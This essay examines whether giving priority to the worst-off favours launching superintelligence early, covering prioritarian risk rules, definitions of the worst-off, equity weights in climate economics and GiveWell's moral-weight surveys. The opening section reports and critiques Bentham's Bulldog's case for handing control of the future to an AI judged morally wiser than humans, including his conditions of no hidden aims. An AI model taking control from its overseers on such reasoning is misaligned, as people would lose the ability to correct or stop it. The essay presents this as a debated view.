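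The essay includes a guess that a future based on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of one based on the correct view. It also includes a guess that a future nobody steered, which Bentham's Bulldog expects if people stay in charge, would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. On these figures, people would lose more than 99% of the possible value by keeping control. Most of that value would belong to vast numbers of future digital minds, so how well people live today hardly affects the total.

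Bentham's Bulldog does not want a handover until there is strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims, has stable preferences, is good at philosophy and has made good decisions where less was at stake, for example in running a company.

A critic would have to answer this case in the same way whether a dying labourer or a rich accountant made it. The most serious difficulty is checking whether an AI has good moral judgement. One reader posted an AI-written critique in the comments at Forethought, and its first objection is that nobody can mark the test because philosophers do not agree on the answers. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better at philosophy than the best humans, but an AI could impress them by sharing their mistakes. The essay compares a human veto over a wise AI to a novice's veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.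 Everyone can see that Carlsen is better because he wins, but moral judgement has no equivalent of winning. In a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable and calls this the biggest part of the challenge.

Another reader argued that people who have spent their lives in an "affluent bubble" cannot be trusted to reason about morality, because they have no sense of the stakes, and that an AI without a body has the same defect. Bentham's Bulldog answered that the case for a handover depends on guarantees that AI can reason morally. The reader's comparison is a problem for the argument from living standards, because anyone who dismisses the accountant for never having known hardship should also hesitate to give power to a system that has never been hungry or ill. Someone who dismisses her could reply that comfort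 distorts her judgement because she has something to protect, whereas an AI might have no interests of its own. That would make the AI more impartial than either person, provided its owners had not trained it to protect their own interests.

### If moral judgements express attitudes

Debunking arguments assume that there is a moral truth independent of people's attitudes. Kahane observes that they have no force against someone who denies this. Suppose that when the accountant calls AI rule wrong, she is expressing disapproval rather than reporting a fact. Comfort may have caused her disapproval, but it cannot have led her away from the moral truth, because on this view there is none. The same goes for the labourer's approval.

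Critics could still object to the beliefs behind these attitudes. Whether an AI will obey its instructions and whether a cure will reach the village are factual questions on any theory of morality, and both comfort and hardship can bias people's answers. The accountant might also have reason to reconsider by her own standards, if she wants her disapproval to express concern for everyone but finds that it disappears when she imagines being poor.

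The larger difference is in how to settle any disagreement that remains. If moral judgements report facts, it makes sense to look for the most reliable judge, who might be a philosopher, a labourer or an AI. If they express attitudes, there may be no expert to find, and people who want to settle the matter peacefully need a compromise. For that case, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that AI should act as if it answered to a parliament of moral views, where each view gets seats in proportion to the share of humanity that would hold it after careful reflection. Neither the accountant's comfort nor the labourer's hardship would change how many seats their views got. Anyone who wanted to give the badly off extra seats would need a reason other than the quality of their judgement, such as the strength of their claim to help.

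## Giving extra weight to the interests of the worst-off

A badly off person may have a stronger claim to help than a comfortable one, whether or not their judgement is any better. This is the fourth step of the argument from living standards, and it is easiest to defend as a claim about interests. Whether giving extra weight to the interests of the worst-off favours launching sooner depends on how the weights treat risk, whether the benefits reach the worst-off, and who the worst-off are.

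### What prioritarianism claims

Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* gave the best-known statement of prioritarianism, the view that benefiting people "matters more the worse off these people are". Otsuka and Voorhoeve illustrate the idea in *Equality versus Priority* with a parent of two teenagers. Ann is healthy, and Ben will soon become disabled. If the family moves to the city, Ben will get specialist care, and lifetime wellbeing will be 60 for Ann and 39 for Ben. If they move to the suburbs, Ann will flourish, and it will be 70 for Ann and 30 for Ben. A utilitarian, who counts all benefits equally, would choose the suburbs because the total is higher (100 against 99). A prioritarian can choose the city, reasoning that nine extra points for Ben matter more than ten for Ann.

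To make this precise, a prioritarian applies a function g to each person's lifetime wellbeing (w) before adding up the results:

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), g must always rise, so that every benefit counts, but ever more slowly, so that a benefit counts for less the better off its recipient already is. If g is the square root, for example, the city scores 13.99 and the suburbs 13.84, so the family should move to the city.

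The theory leaves open how strong the priority should be. In Parfit's own version of the case, the children have 20 and 10 in the city and 25 and 9 in the suburbs. With the square root, the suburbs come out better, and only a function that flattens more sharply would favour the city. Parfit thought people could only use their judgement to decide how much priority to give.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler offers one argument for giving the worst-off some priority. Suppose that Iris is better off than Juan, and that a policy would take ten points of wellbeing from her and give them to him, leaving him no better off than she is. Each has a claim to the outcome that is better for them, and each has ten points at stake. If their levels of wellbeing affect the strength of their claims at all, Juan's must be stronger. A utilitarian can answer that their levels make no difference, because a point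 of wellbeing is worth the same in any life. Even if Adler is right that worse-off people have the stronger claim when the same amount is at stake, a large enough benefit to comfortable people can still outweigh a small one to the worst-off.

Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse-off, even when a better-off person would benefit equally. This is easy to confuse with the idea that money does more good for the poor. An extra $1,000 usually helps the labourer more than the accountant, so a utilitarian would often give it to the labourer as well. Bostrom gives the example of a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home. A hundred-dollar bill might help that person as much as it would help a poor one, but a prioritarian would still give it to the poor one. Jones's formula for the value of consumption already accounts for money doing more good for the poor, so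 anyone who adds priority weights to it has to justify them separately to avoid counting the same fact twice.

Prioritarians also differ from egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself. Prioritarians care about how badly a person's life is going, not how it compares with other people's lives. Parfit compares being badly off to being high on a mountain, where people find it hard to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

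The difference matters when a disaster harms the better off and helps nobody. An egalitarian has to say that such a disaster is good in one way, because it reduces inequality. Parfit calls this the *levelling down objection*, and human extinction is an extreme case of it. Suppose that Ruth's lifetime wellbeing would be 64 and Sam's 16, but a catastrophe cuts their lives short at 36 and 9. The gap shrinks from 48 points to 27. An egalitarian who measures inequality by gaps would have to count this as a good effect of the catastrophe. One who uses ratios would not, because Ruth still has four times as much as Sam. A prioritarian would count only the losses to Ruth and Sam. The egalitarians Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept that levelling down is good in one respect, because it removes an unfairness, but they can still think it bad overall.

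According to a third view, *maximin*, the best choice is the one that makes the worst-off person's life as good as possible. For example, a pill could either cure a thousand people of a serious chronic illness or stop one man's headaches from getting slightly worse, and the man has the same illness as well as his headaches. He is the worst-off, so under maximin he should get the pill, whereas a prioritarian would cure the thousand.

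### Why priority might favour an earlier launch

Bostrom thinks that priority for the worse-off favours an earlier launch because they have less to lose and more to gain, and because the old and sick are less able to wait for better odds. If the choice is between launching today at a 20% risk and launching in five years at a 10% risk, waiting raises a well-off person's chance of surviving to enjoy a successful launch by about 1.4 percentage points and lowers a badly-off person's by about 3.8. In a group of three well-off people and one badly-off person, waiting is slightly better if everyone's interests count equally, because the three gain 4.3 points between them and the other loses 3.8. If the badly-off person's interests count double, their loss counts as 7.6 points, and launching today is better.

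In this example, the weights apply to each person's chance of a good outcome. A prioritarian could instead apply them to how people's lives turn out, which can reverse the result.

### Two ways of giving priority under risk

Suppose that a successful launch would raise both Ruth and Sam to 100, while failure would leave Ruth at 36 and Sam at 9. The launch is in Ruth's interest if the risk of failure is below 56%, and in Sam's if it is below 92%. If the risk is between 56% and 92%, the launch is in Sam's interest but not in Ruth's.

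Someone who counts their interests equally compares totals. The total is 80 without a launch, 200 if a launch succeeds and 45 if it fails. Success would add 120 points and failure would subtract 35, so the highest acceptable risk of failure is 120/155, or about 77%.

A prioritarian can apply the square root to each person's *expected wellbeing*, which is the average of their possible levels of wellbeing, weighted by probability. If x is the risk of failure, Ruth's expected wellbeing is 100 − 64x and Sam's is 100 − 91x. Without a launch, the square roots of 64 and 16 add up to 12. The launch is therefore better when

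√(100 − 64x) + √(100 − 91x) > 12

which is true up to a risk of about 81.5%. Philosophers call this *ex ante* prioritarianism.

The other method, *ex post* prioritarianism, applies the square root to the final outcomes and then averages the scores. Success scores 10 + 10 = 20 and failure scores 6 + 3 = 9, so the launch is better when

20(1 − x) + 9x > 12

which is true up to a risk of 8/11, or about 73%.

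The expected-wellbeing version accepts more risk than the plain sum because it gives extra weight to Sam, who has the worse prospects and stands to gain more. The final-outcome version also gives extra weight to bad outcomes, whoever suffers them. On the plain sum, the possible gain is 3.4 times the possible loss (120 against 35). Taking square roots of the final outcomes reduces this to 2.7 times (8 against 3), because a point gained at a high level of wellbeing counts for less than a point lost at a lower level.

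The two versions differ more when the worst-off get stronger priority. If a logarithm replaces the square root, the highest acceptable risk is 85% under the expected-wellbeing version and 66% under the final-outcome version. The difference shrinks when success would bring a larger benefit. If success gave Ruth and Sam 1,400 points each, the highest acceptable risk would be at least 95% under the plain sum and both square-root versions.

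The final-outcome version is sometimes less cautious than the plain sum. Suppose Sam is a young child who is about to die, and his lifetime wellbeing will be 4 if there is no launch or if the launch fails. A launch could then help him but couldn't make him worse off. In this case, the final-outcome version accepts a risk of up to 83.3%, compared with 82.5% for the plain sum.

All these figures assume that Sam shares in a success. If success raises Ruth to 100 but leaves Sam at 16, the highest acceptable risks fall sharply:

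| How interests count | Both gain from success | Only Ruth gains |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 77% | 51% |
| Square root of expected wellbeing | 81.5% | 45% |
| Square root of final outcomes | 73% | 40% |

If Sam gains nothing, both forms of priority support more caution than the plain sum does. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on the benefits reaching the worst-off, and the labourer has reason to doubt they would reach him. Someone who gives priority to the labourer and shares his doubts may have reason to oppose an early launch.

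### Arguments for each version

The main objection to the final-outcome version is that it can rule out a gamble that is in everyone's interest. Suppose two people are both in Ruth's position and the risk of failure is 55%. Each can expect 64.8 points with a launch and 64 without one, so launching is slightly better for both. But the final-outcome version rules out any risk above 50%, even though the two people would be equally well off in every outcome. The economist Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, finds this kind of paternalism hard to justify.

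Otsuka and Voorhoeve make a similar objection using a single child, Cathy, who has an even chance of becoming disabled. In the city, her wellbeing would be 60 without the disability and 39 with it. In the suburbs, it would be 70 or 30. The suburbs are slightly better for her on average (50 against 49.5), but the final-outcome version favours the city, as it did for Ann and Ben. If her parent chooses the suburbs and she becomes disabled, the parent can truthfully tell her that it was the best bet for her. Nobody could tell Ben that, because only Ann could have gained from the suburbs. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that the final-outcome version wrongly treats two possible futures of one person like the lives of two different people.

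Defenders have several replies. Agmon and Hitchens suggest that a prioritarian who also values autonomy can treat Cathy differently, by choosing for her as she would choose for herself. Others question whether expected wellbeing is the right measure of her interests. If a possible loss matters more to her than an equal possible gain, the city may be the better choice for her. *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (Adler and Holtug 2025) describes an argument that builds on this. If everyone's interests under risk follow a flattening curve, then, given some standard assumptions, morality should use the same curve. The final-outcome version would then never reject a gamble that was in everyone's interest. This reply works only if the caution that is good for individuals exactly matches the priority that morality gives to the worst-off, which would be a coincidence unless one explained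 the other.

Adler favours the final-outcome version. Voorhoeve (2013), reviewing Adler's book on wellbeing and fair distribution in *Matthew D. Adler*, describes the book's core idea as choosing large public policies by the expected sum of people's priority-weighted wellbeing. This follows the usual theory of rational choice under risk, which scores each outcome and picks the option with the best average score. It also avoids a serious problem with the expected-wellbeing version, which can approve a policy that is certain to turn out badly by that version's own standards.

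Fleurbaey illustrates that problem with climate change. Suppose that warming will either help people at high latitudes and harm people in the tropics, or do the reverse, and nobody knows which. Either way, the result will be much worse than no warming. But if each person is as likely to gain as to lose, nobody's expected wellbeing might fall, and the warming would then count as harmless under the expected-wellbeing version.

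An AI race could have the same structure. Suppose two countries each have a wellbeing of 49, and a race would leave the winner with 80 and the loser with 20. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect 50, so the expected-wellbeing version favours the race. But whoever wins, the square roots of the two countries' wellbeing would add up to 13.4, compared with 14 without a race. Someone who knew the winner in advance and applied the expected-wellbeing version would therefore oppose the race.

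The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a proof that, if people's interests follow their expected wellbeing, no prioritarian rule can avoid both problems in every case. Fleurbaey proposes a compromise. For each outcome, he finds the *equally distributed equivalent*, the level of wellbeing that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it. He then averages these levels over the possible outcomes. With square roots, not launching is as good as 36 points each for Ruth and Sam, success is as good as 100 each, and failure is as good as about 20 each. The highest acceptable risk is then about 80%. For two people who are both in Ruth's position, the rule allows a risk of up to 56%, the same as each would accept for themselves. It also rules out the AI race.

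One drawback of the compromise, which Fleurbaey acknowledges, is that the right decision about the living can depend on how well dead people lived. If the calculation for Ruth and Sam also included 28 dead people with a lifetime wellbeing of 16 each, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 80% to 74%, even though the launch could not affect the dead. The final-outcome version avoids this because people whom a decision cannot affect add the same amount to every option.

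Which rule suits AI depends largely on whether people would win and lose together. Otsuka and Voorhoeve compare two families in which each of two children has an even chance of becoming disabled. In the first, exactly one child will become disabled, so moving to the suburbs would certainly benefit the healthy child at the disabled child's expense. In the second, either both children will become disabled or neither will, so their interests never conflict and the parent has less reason to refuse the suburbs. Extinction is more like the second family's risk, because everybody loses at once. Fleurbaey's rule and the expected-wellbeing version fit that case best, and in the example of Ruth and Sam, both rules allow slightly more risk than the plain sum does. If an AI launch would create winners and losers, its risk is more like the first family's, and the expected-wellbeing version is a poor guide.

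Some people resist even a shared gamble that is in everyone's interest, because they think a catastrophe must be avoided no matter what. Fleurbaey suspects that they are worrying about the generations who would never be born. If those generations matter, he argues, the calculation should include them from the start. Bostrom's person-affecting analysis leaves them out, so people who resist the gamble may be objecting to that omission rather than to how he weighs the interests of the living.

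### Who counts as worst-off

Giving priority to the worst-off requires some way of identifying them, and each obvious measure misses people whose lives are going very badly:

| Measure | Who counts as worst-off | Who it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A destitute farm worker | A child with terminal cancer in a rich family |
| Health | A millionaire with a month to live | A healthy man in a prison camp |
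| Life satisfaction | A well-paid lawyer with severe depression | A baby, who cannot answer, or someone who has grown used to hardship |
| Whole-life wellbeing | A child who dies at six | A woman in agony after 70 good years |

Whether we define the worst-off by income or by health affects the launch date. Many people with very low incomes are young and healthy, and could wait ten years for a safer launch. Terminally ill people cannot, so priority by health favours an early launch more strongly than priority by income does. Bostrom's argument may best fit severely ill people in rich countries, because they have little time left and good hospitals would probably give them new treatments early. Yet a measure based on income would treat them as well-off.

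Parfit distinguishes three groups who might deserve priority: people whose lives as a whole are worse, people who are worse off at the moment, and people with the most urgent needs. He imagines a choice between paying for seaside holidays for the poor and slightly relieving a painful illness that occasionally affects the rich. Everyone involved would rather have the holiday than that much relief, so the poor, who are worse off, would also gain more. Someone who would still relieve the pain first gives priority to urgent needs rather than to the worst-off people. Parfit does not find this view absurd, but it differs from prioritarianism as he discusses it.

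Sharp and Millum, in *Prioritarianism for Global Health Investments*, favour judging who is worst off by total disadvantage over a lifetime. A narrower approach adds up the quality-adjusted years in a person's life, but Herlitz argues that it relies on implausible assumptions. A clear weakness of this approach is that it measures only health, so a healthy man who spends 50 years in a prison camp would count as better off than a wealthy, contented woman with a chronic illness.

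Prioritarianism's standard formula uses lifetime wellbeing, so a whole-life measure fits it most naturally. Such a measure counts both a child who dies at six and a labourer who has been poor since birth, but it gives less weight to present suffering than many people would like.

### Four ways of counting age

Even people who agree to look at whole lives can disagree about what age adds to the picture. Bostrom considers four views. To compare them, suppose that a woman of 80 can expect to live to 89, and her granddaughter of 20 to 95. If the square root applies to the number of years, the views give these extra weights to a small benefit:

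| What makes someone worse off | Grandmother | Granddaughter | Who gets extra weight | Effect on launch date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer years left | 9 | 75 | Grandmother, 2.9 times | Earlier |
| Fewer years lived | 80 | 20 | Granddaughter, 2 times | Later |
| Fewer years in total | 89 | 95 | Grandmother, 1.03 times | Slightly earlier |
| Falling short of about 70 years | Already past 70 | 50 years short | Granddaughter | Later |

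The case for counting *years left* is that being close to sickness and death is unfortunate. This view gives more weight to old people, whose interests favour an early launch. But it also implies that, other things equal, a man of 90 with five years left is worse off than a man of 30 with 15 years left, who will die at 45.

Counting *years lived* treats old people as better off because they have already enjoyed more life. This favours a later launch, though perhaps not enough to outweigh the interests of other badly off people who need an early one. Bostrom rejects the view with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim merely for having lived less.

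Counting *total years* gives the two equal claims, which Bostrom finds more plausible. In rich countries, this view also favours an earlier launch. If recent trends continue, people of about 80 there have the shortest expected lives, because young people can expect decades of medical progress and centenarians have already outlived most people. But the grandmother's interests get only about 3% more weight than her granddaughter's, which would hardly change the best launch date. The difference in weight would be much larger if another technology were going to extend life greatly in, say, 30 years. People who would die before then would be far worse off than people who would live to benefit, so giving them priority would favour an earlier launch.

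Bostrom leaves the effect in poor countries open, because many children there die in infancy and those who survive can expect much longer lives. A newborn who will die at two has one of the shortest lives of all, but officials who use the average life expectancy for all newborns will treat that child as having the same prospects as one who will reach 70. So who counts as worst-off also depends on whether officials use expected or final outcomes.

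On the *full cup* view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. This view favours a considerably later launch because it makes centuries of extra life worth less and gives more weight to young people, who may not reach 70 and could lose decades if a launch fails. Old people have already had their full share, so they have little to lose.

Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness, loneliness and lost independence that often come with it. If superintelligence restored people's health and their friends lived on, life after 70 could be as valuable as life before 70. He cites a study in which hospital patients aged 80 and over placed a high value on staying alive even without these changes. Those who survived another year were even less willing to give up time alive for better health.

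This is a good reply to the claim that later years are worth little, but it does not answer the related *fair innings* view, which is about fairness. Its supporters can agree that a 90-year-old would benefit from another century and still think that people who have not reached a normal lifespan should come first. Bostrom distinguishes the two views and points out that if living to 500 became normal, a fair innings would presumably get longer too.

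Fairness to the young also complicates any attempt to identify the worst-off before a launch. A healthy nine-year-old in a comfortable family is not badly off on most of these measures. But if a failed launch killed everyone, that child would have had one of the shortest lives of anyone alive today. Suppose that the child would otherwise live to 81, that success would mean living to 100, and that each year counts as one point. On the plain sum, the launch is in the child's interest up to a risk of 21%, but on the final-outcome version with square roots, the highest acceptable risk is 14%. If success meant living to 1,400, these limits would rise to 95% and 83%.

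## Weighting whole countries and populations

*Population-level weighting* gives everyone in a country or group the same extra weight, based on the group's average condition. It is quicker and cheaper than identifying the worst-off one person at a time, because officials would have to find out each person's income, health and prospects, but can look up the average income or life expectancy of almost any country in minutes.

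Suppose that a poor country of 100 million people and a rich country of 50 million must make a joint decision about AI. In the poor country 60% approve of a proposal, and in the rich country 40% do. The result depends on how they count:

| Rule | Approval |
|---|---|
| Every person counts equally | 53% |
| Each country counts equally | 50% |
| Each person in the poor country counts three times | 57% |

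The last rule triples the weight of the poor country's bankers and landlords, and gives nothing extra to people sleeping rough in the rich country. Its result can also mislead. Suppose that opinion within the two countries divides like this:

| Group | People | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| Poor people in the poor country | 80 million | 46 million |
| Comfortable people in the poor country | 20 million | 14 million |
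| Poor people in the rich country | 10 million | 2 million |
| Comfortable people in the rich country | 40 million | 18 million |

Across both countries, 53% of poor people approve (48 million of 90 million), as do 53% of comfortable people (32 million of 60 million). Tripling the weight of every poor person, wherever they live, would therefore leave the result at 53%. The rise to 57% comes entirely from weighting people by nationality, and reading it as the opinion of the poor would be an ecological fallacy.

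### The price of a life

Since the 1990s, climate economists have argued about how much weight to give people in rich and poor countries. To compare deaths from global warming with lost crops or the cost of new power stations, they often put a money value on each death. *The Use of Average Damages*, part of a 2001 report by the United Nations' climate panel (IPCC), explains the usual method. If each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $1 million for a measure that saves one life on average. Economists call this $1 million the *value of a statistical life*. This value is usually lower in poor countries, where people have less to spend.

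In 1995 a draft chapter for the panel, whose lead author was the economist David Pearce, used values of this kind. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995), in *Global row over value of human life*, reported that the values ranged from $1.5 million in the richest countries to $100,000 in poorer ones. According to Lean (1995), in *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World*, the economists conceded in their documents that the values "reflect discrimination against the less well off". They estimated the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5% to 2% of the world economy, less than some estimates of the cost of cutting emissions. Most of the deaths would be in developing countries, so the low values there reduced the estimated cost of warming.

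At a meeting in Geneva that July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries refused to accept a summary of the chapter. They wanted a single value for every life, preferably the higher one. David Pearce would not revise the work. Times Higher Education quotes his defence that the report "simply says that people value risks differently" and that their incomes affect those valuations. This is a reasonable description of what people would pay, but once economists add the figures together to advise the whole world, each figure also determines how much a death counts.

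The two sides also disagreed about whether the values affected the conclusion. David Pearce said that averaging them would change little, while the summary eventually stated that valuing all lives equally would have reversed the result. Both claims could be true, because lives can be valued equally at a low level or a high one. Suppose that warming kills two people in rich countries and eight in poor ones. At the disputed values, the deaths cost $3.8 million. Valuing all ten lives at the average of $380,000 leaves that total unchanged, but valuing them at $1.5 million each raises it to $15 million. Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce later accepted that estimates of the damage are quite sensitive to such choices, in a reply to their critics titled *Extensions and alternatives to climate change impact valuation* (1998).

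The 2001 report described a compromise in which one average value is used for everyone. This is the same as giving poor people's money more weight. Suppose one person earns $30,000 a year and another earns $2,000, the average income is $8,000, and each values their life at 50 times their income. Unweighted, their lives are worth $1.5 million and $100,000. Multiplying each value by the average income divided by the person's own income (about 0.27 for the first person and 4 for the second) brings both to $400,000. The IPCC (2007) later wrote that the aim of using a uniform average was "to treat all human beings as equal".

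### Equity weights and Circular A-4

Economists can apply the same idea to any cost or benefit, using what they call *equity weights* or *distributional weights*. A common formula is

weight = (group's income ÷ reference income)^(−η)

Here η (eta) sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, as γ does in Jones's formula. If η is 1, an extra dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the reference income as for someone with the reference income.

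In November 2023, the White House budget office, OMB, adopted an approach of this kind in Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. The new version replaced one from 2003 (OMB, 2023). It suggested a value of 1.4 for η, with the median American income as the reference. A group on half that income would get a weight of about 2.6, and a group on a third of it nearly 5. Agencies did not have to use weights, but those that did had to apply them to every cost and benefit in the analysis.

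Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) found that this weighting raised the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, nearly eightfold. With very little discounting of future wellbeing, the weighted figure was over $1,300 a tonne, compared with the Environmental Protection Agency's unweighted estimate of $190. The effect is so large because the median American income is higher than about 90% of incomes worldwide, so the weights increase the estimated damage almost everywhere outside the United States.

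The result also depends heavily on η. With an η of 1, weighting multiplies the social cost of carbon by about 4, and with an η of 2, by more than 25. Economists can look for evidence about η in how people treat risk and save for the future, but deciding that the same number should apply to comparisons between an American and a Kenyan takes a further judgement.

For a regulation that affects only Americans, Prest and colleagues suggest that agencies could naturally divide people by income, so a poor family in California would get the same weight as an equally poor family in Mississippi. Their climate calculation instead gives each country a single weight, and they acknowledge that this ignores inequality within countries. Zito Guerriero argues that the reasoning behind weights for countries should apply equally to individuals within a country.

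According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new American guidance applied to proposed rules from March 2024 until OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. In April 2025, Vought (2025) also revoked the 2023 guidance on federal spending programmes and restored a 1992 version, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. Distributional weights have lasted longer elsewhere. Prest and colleagues report that Britain allows them and that the German government uses them in its official social cost of carbon.

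### Asking poor households

Equity weights use poor people's incomes to estimate what matters to them. The charity evaluator GiveWell tried asking them directly. It recommends charities based on how much good they do per dollar, so it has to compare saving a child from malaria with giving poor families money. In 2019 it paid the research organisation IDinsight to find out how people in extreme poverty would make that comparison.

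*Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey. The researchers chose two areas of Kenya and two of Ghana with high rates of poverty and child mortality. In each village or urban community, local leaders ranked households by wealth, and the researchers then checked the households' poverty with a standard index. They surveyed 1,820 adults, 44% of whom could read and write. The adults' households consumed about $750 per person a year, adjusted for local prices. The sample was not meant to represent either country as a whole.

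The interviewers asked two main kinds of question. In the first, they described a disease that would kill 20 people in 1,000 over ten years and asked what people would pay, in instalments if they liked, for a medicine that would cut this to 15. They asked this about medicine for the people themselves and for one of their children. In the second, they asked people to choose between programmes for their community, as a local decision-maker would. For example, one programme might save six children and give $1,000 to each of five families, while the other might save five children and give $1,000 to each of ten families.

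On average, people said they would pay $393 to reduce their own risk of death by 5 in 1,000, which implies a value of about $79,000 per life. This is more than double what economists would predict by the standard method, which adjusts figures from rich countries for income. It also implies that people valued a year of life at roughly four to five times their annual consumption. Jones's figure for Americans is about six times, so relative to consumption, these very poor people valued life almost as much as Americans do. The answers were hypothetical, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that people this poor have little to lose.

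When choosing between programmes, 38% of people refused to give up a child's life for any sum, even $1,000 each for 10,000 families. Some said that life is sacred and cannot be compared with money. Others doubted that the cash would be handed out or spent well. The share who always refused was 24% in Kenya and 52% in Ghana.

People also gave different answers as parents and patients than as decision-makers. What they would pay implied that a young child's life was worth about 1.1 times as much as that of an adult under 40, while their choices for the community implied a ratio of about nine. The second estimate is rough, because the same calculation gave people over 40 a negative value, which Redfern and colleagues say nobody should take literally. Still, the difference suggests that what people would pay for themselves and their families is a poor guide to what they think is right for a community.

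GiveWell expresses its values as *moral weights*. In the table below, a weight of 100 means that preventing one death matters as much as doubling 100 people's consumption for a year. The first three rows come from GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) and the last from GiveWell (2025).

| Source of the weights | Child under five | Older person |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
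| Survey, from what people would pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, from choices between programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell's weights after the survey | 100 | 100 |

GiveWell moved its weights towards the survey's results but did not adopt them outright. The following year it surveyed about 70 of its largest donors and used their answers for 60% of its weights for different ages (GiveWell 2020). Another 10% came from a staff member's weights, and the remaining 30% came from the number of years of life lost at each age, partly as a stand-in for the Kenyan and Ghanaian answers, which were too uneven to use directly. The basic ratio of 100 to 1 between preventing a death and doubling someone's consumption still informs GiveWell's decisions.

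IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* calls this work a "practical power shift" and suggests that GiveWell may be among the world's most democratic private foundations. That seems generous, because although poor people's answers helped to move money towards charities that save young children, GiveWell decided how far to follow them, and donors had more influence on the weights for age.

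GiveWell had serious doubts about the answers. Only about a third of respondents could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk, and people would not pay twice as much for a medicine that was twice as effective. Some may also have chosen to save lives because choosing cash would have sounded callous. IDinsight tried improved methods in Kenya and India in 2025. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that about a quarter of respondents still refused to trade a child's life for any amount of cash, and that the new methods did not make answers more consistent. A survey about gambling on AI would also ask people to judge probabilities, so it would need to test whether they understood them.

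### Counting benefits and counting opinions

These cases involve two kinds of weight that are easy to confuse: weight on people's interests and weight on their moral opinions.

Equity weights apply only to interests. A higher weight on a Kenyan farmer's flood losses gives no extra weight to his views about climate policy. The IDinsight survey covered both interests and opinions. The amount a woman would pay for medicine is evidence of what matters to her, but when she chooses between programmes, she expresses a view about what her community should do, including for people she has never met.

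Someone can accept her evidence about the benefits but reject her moral opinion. GiveWell suggests that how much to defer to such a survey depends partly on whether wellbeing means getting what one prefers, whether one shares the respondents' moral reasoning, and whether they know more about the relevant facts. *Beneficiary preferences*, a blog post on the project, also says it is unclear what it means to follow the preferences of the people affected, or what would justify doing so.

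The rule in the opening example counted approval, so tripling the poor country's weight meant giving extra weight to its people's opinions. That requires a justification other than the fact that they would gain more from a cure or a wage.

### Objections to weighting by population

The most basic objection to population-level weights is that they treat people unequally for reasons unrelated to their own lives. Two farm workers on opposite sides of a border may earn the same, eat the same food and have the same disease. If one lives in a country with a rich capital city, his interests count for less. Prioritarians should object to this as much as anyone, because it gives different priority to people who are equally badly off.

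Another problem is that people within a country disagree. Tripling the poor country's weight triples the weight of the 40 million people there who disapprove as well as the 60 million who approve. It would be worse to let the majority in each country cast the whole country's weight, as some voting systems do. With triple weight for the poor country, the proposal would then pass with 86% support, although only 53% of people want it. Opinion was also divided in the Ghana survey, where about half of the respondents refused every trade of lives for cash and about half did not, so no single weight could represent both groups.

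The results also depend on where borders lie. If the two countries merged, nobody would belong to a poor country, and approval would fall from 57% to 53% without anyone changing their mind. If a poor province then seceded, its people would regain their extra weight.

Borders affect equity weights too. Suppose half the people in a country earn a third of the reference income and half earn all of it. Average income is two-thirds of the reference, so with an η of 1.4 everyone gets a weight of about 1.8. If the two halves became separate countries, their weights would be 4.7 and 1, which average 2.8. A disaster that cost everyone $100 would therefore count for much more after the split, even though each person would be hurt no more than before.

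Weights would also give governments a reason to misreport. With an η of 1.4, a government that understated average income by 10% would raise its people's weight by about 16%. Outside auditors could catch some of this by checking tax records or electricity use. Measures such as life satisfaction would be much harder to check, because people can understate them by giving a lower number.

### Whether equal weights are neutral

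Supporters of equity weights can reply that leaving them out favours the rich. When economists add up what people would pay, a rich person's wishes count for more because they have more money. At the values disputed in 1995, saving one life in the richest countries was worth as much as saving 15 in the poorer ones. Anyone who rejects equity weights because all people should count equally has to reject unweighted sums too.

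Some climate models build in the same preference more openly. They use *Negishi weights*, which give more weight to the wellbeing of people in richer regions, just enough to offset the smaller benefit they get from an extra dollar. If η is 1, a person with 15 times the income gets 15 times the weight. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) compares these with equal weights and shows that equal weights lead to a higher worldwide carbon price only if poorer nations prefer a higher price than richer nations do. Removing a bias towards the rich therefore does not always favour the same policy.

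Defenders of unweighted analysis say that governments should choose the policies with the largest total gains and then use taxes and transfers to share them. Weights can justify waste. With a weight of 2.6 on people at half the median income, a project passes if it costs median earners $100 and gives poorer people $40, because $40 counts as about $104. Giving the poorer people the $100 directly would help them much more. But this works only if someone does hand over the money, and Prest and colleagues observe that such compensation is rare. The IPCC's 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* states that separating efficiency from fairness is valid for policy only if institutions that can redistribute the costs exist or can be created. A tax office can sometimes do this within a country, but it is much harder between countries.

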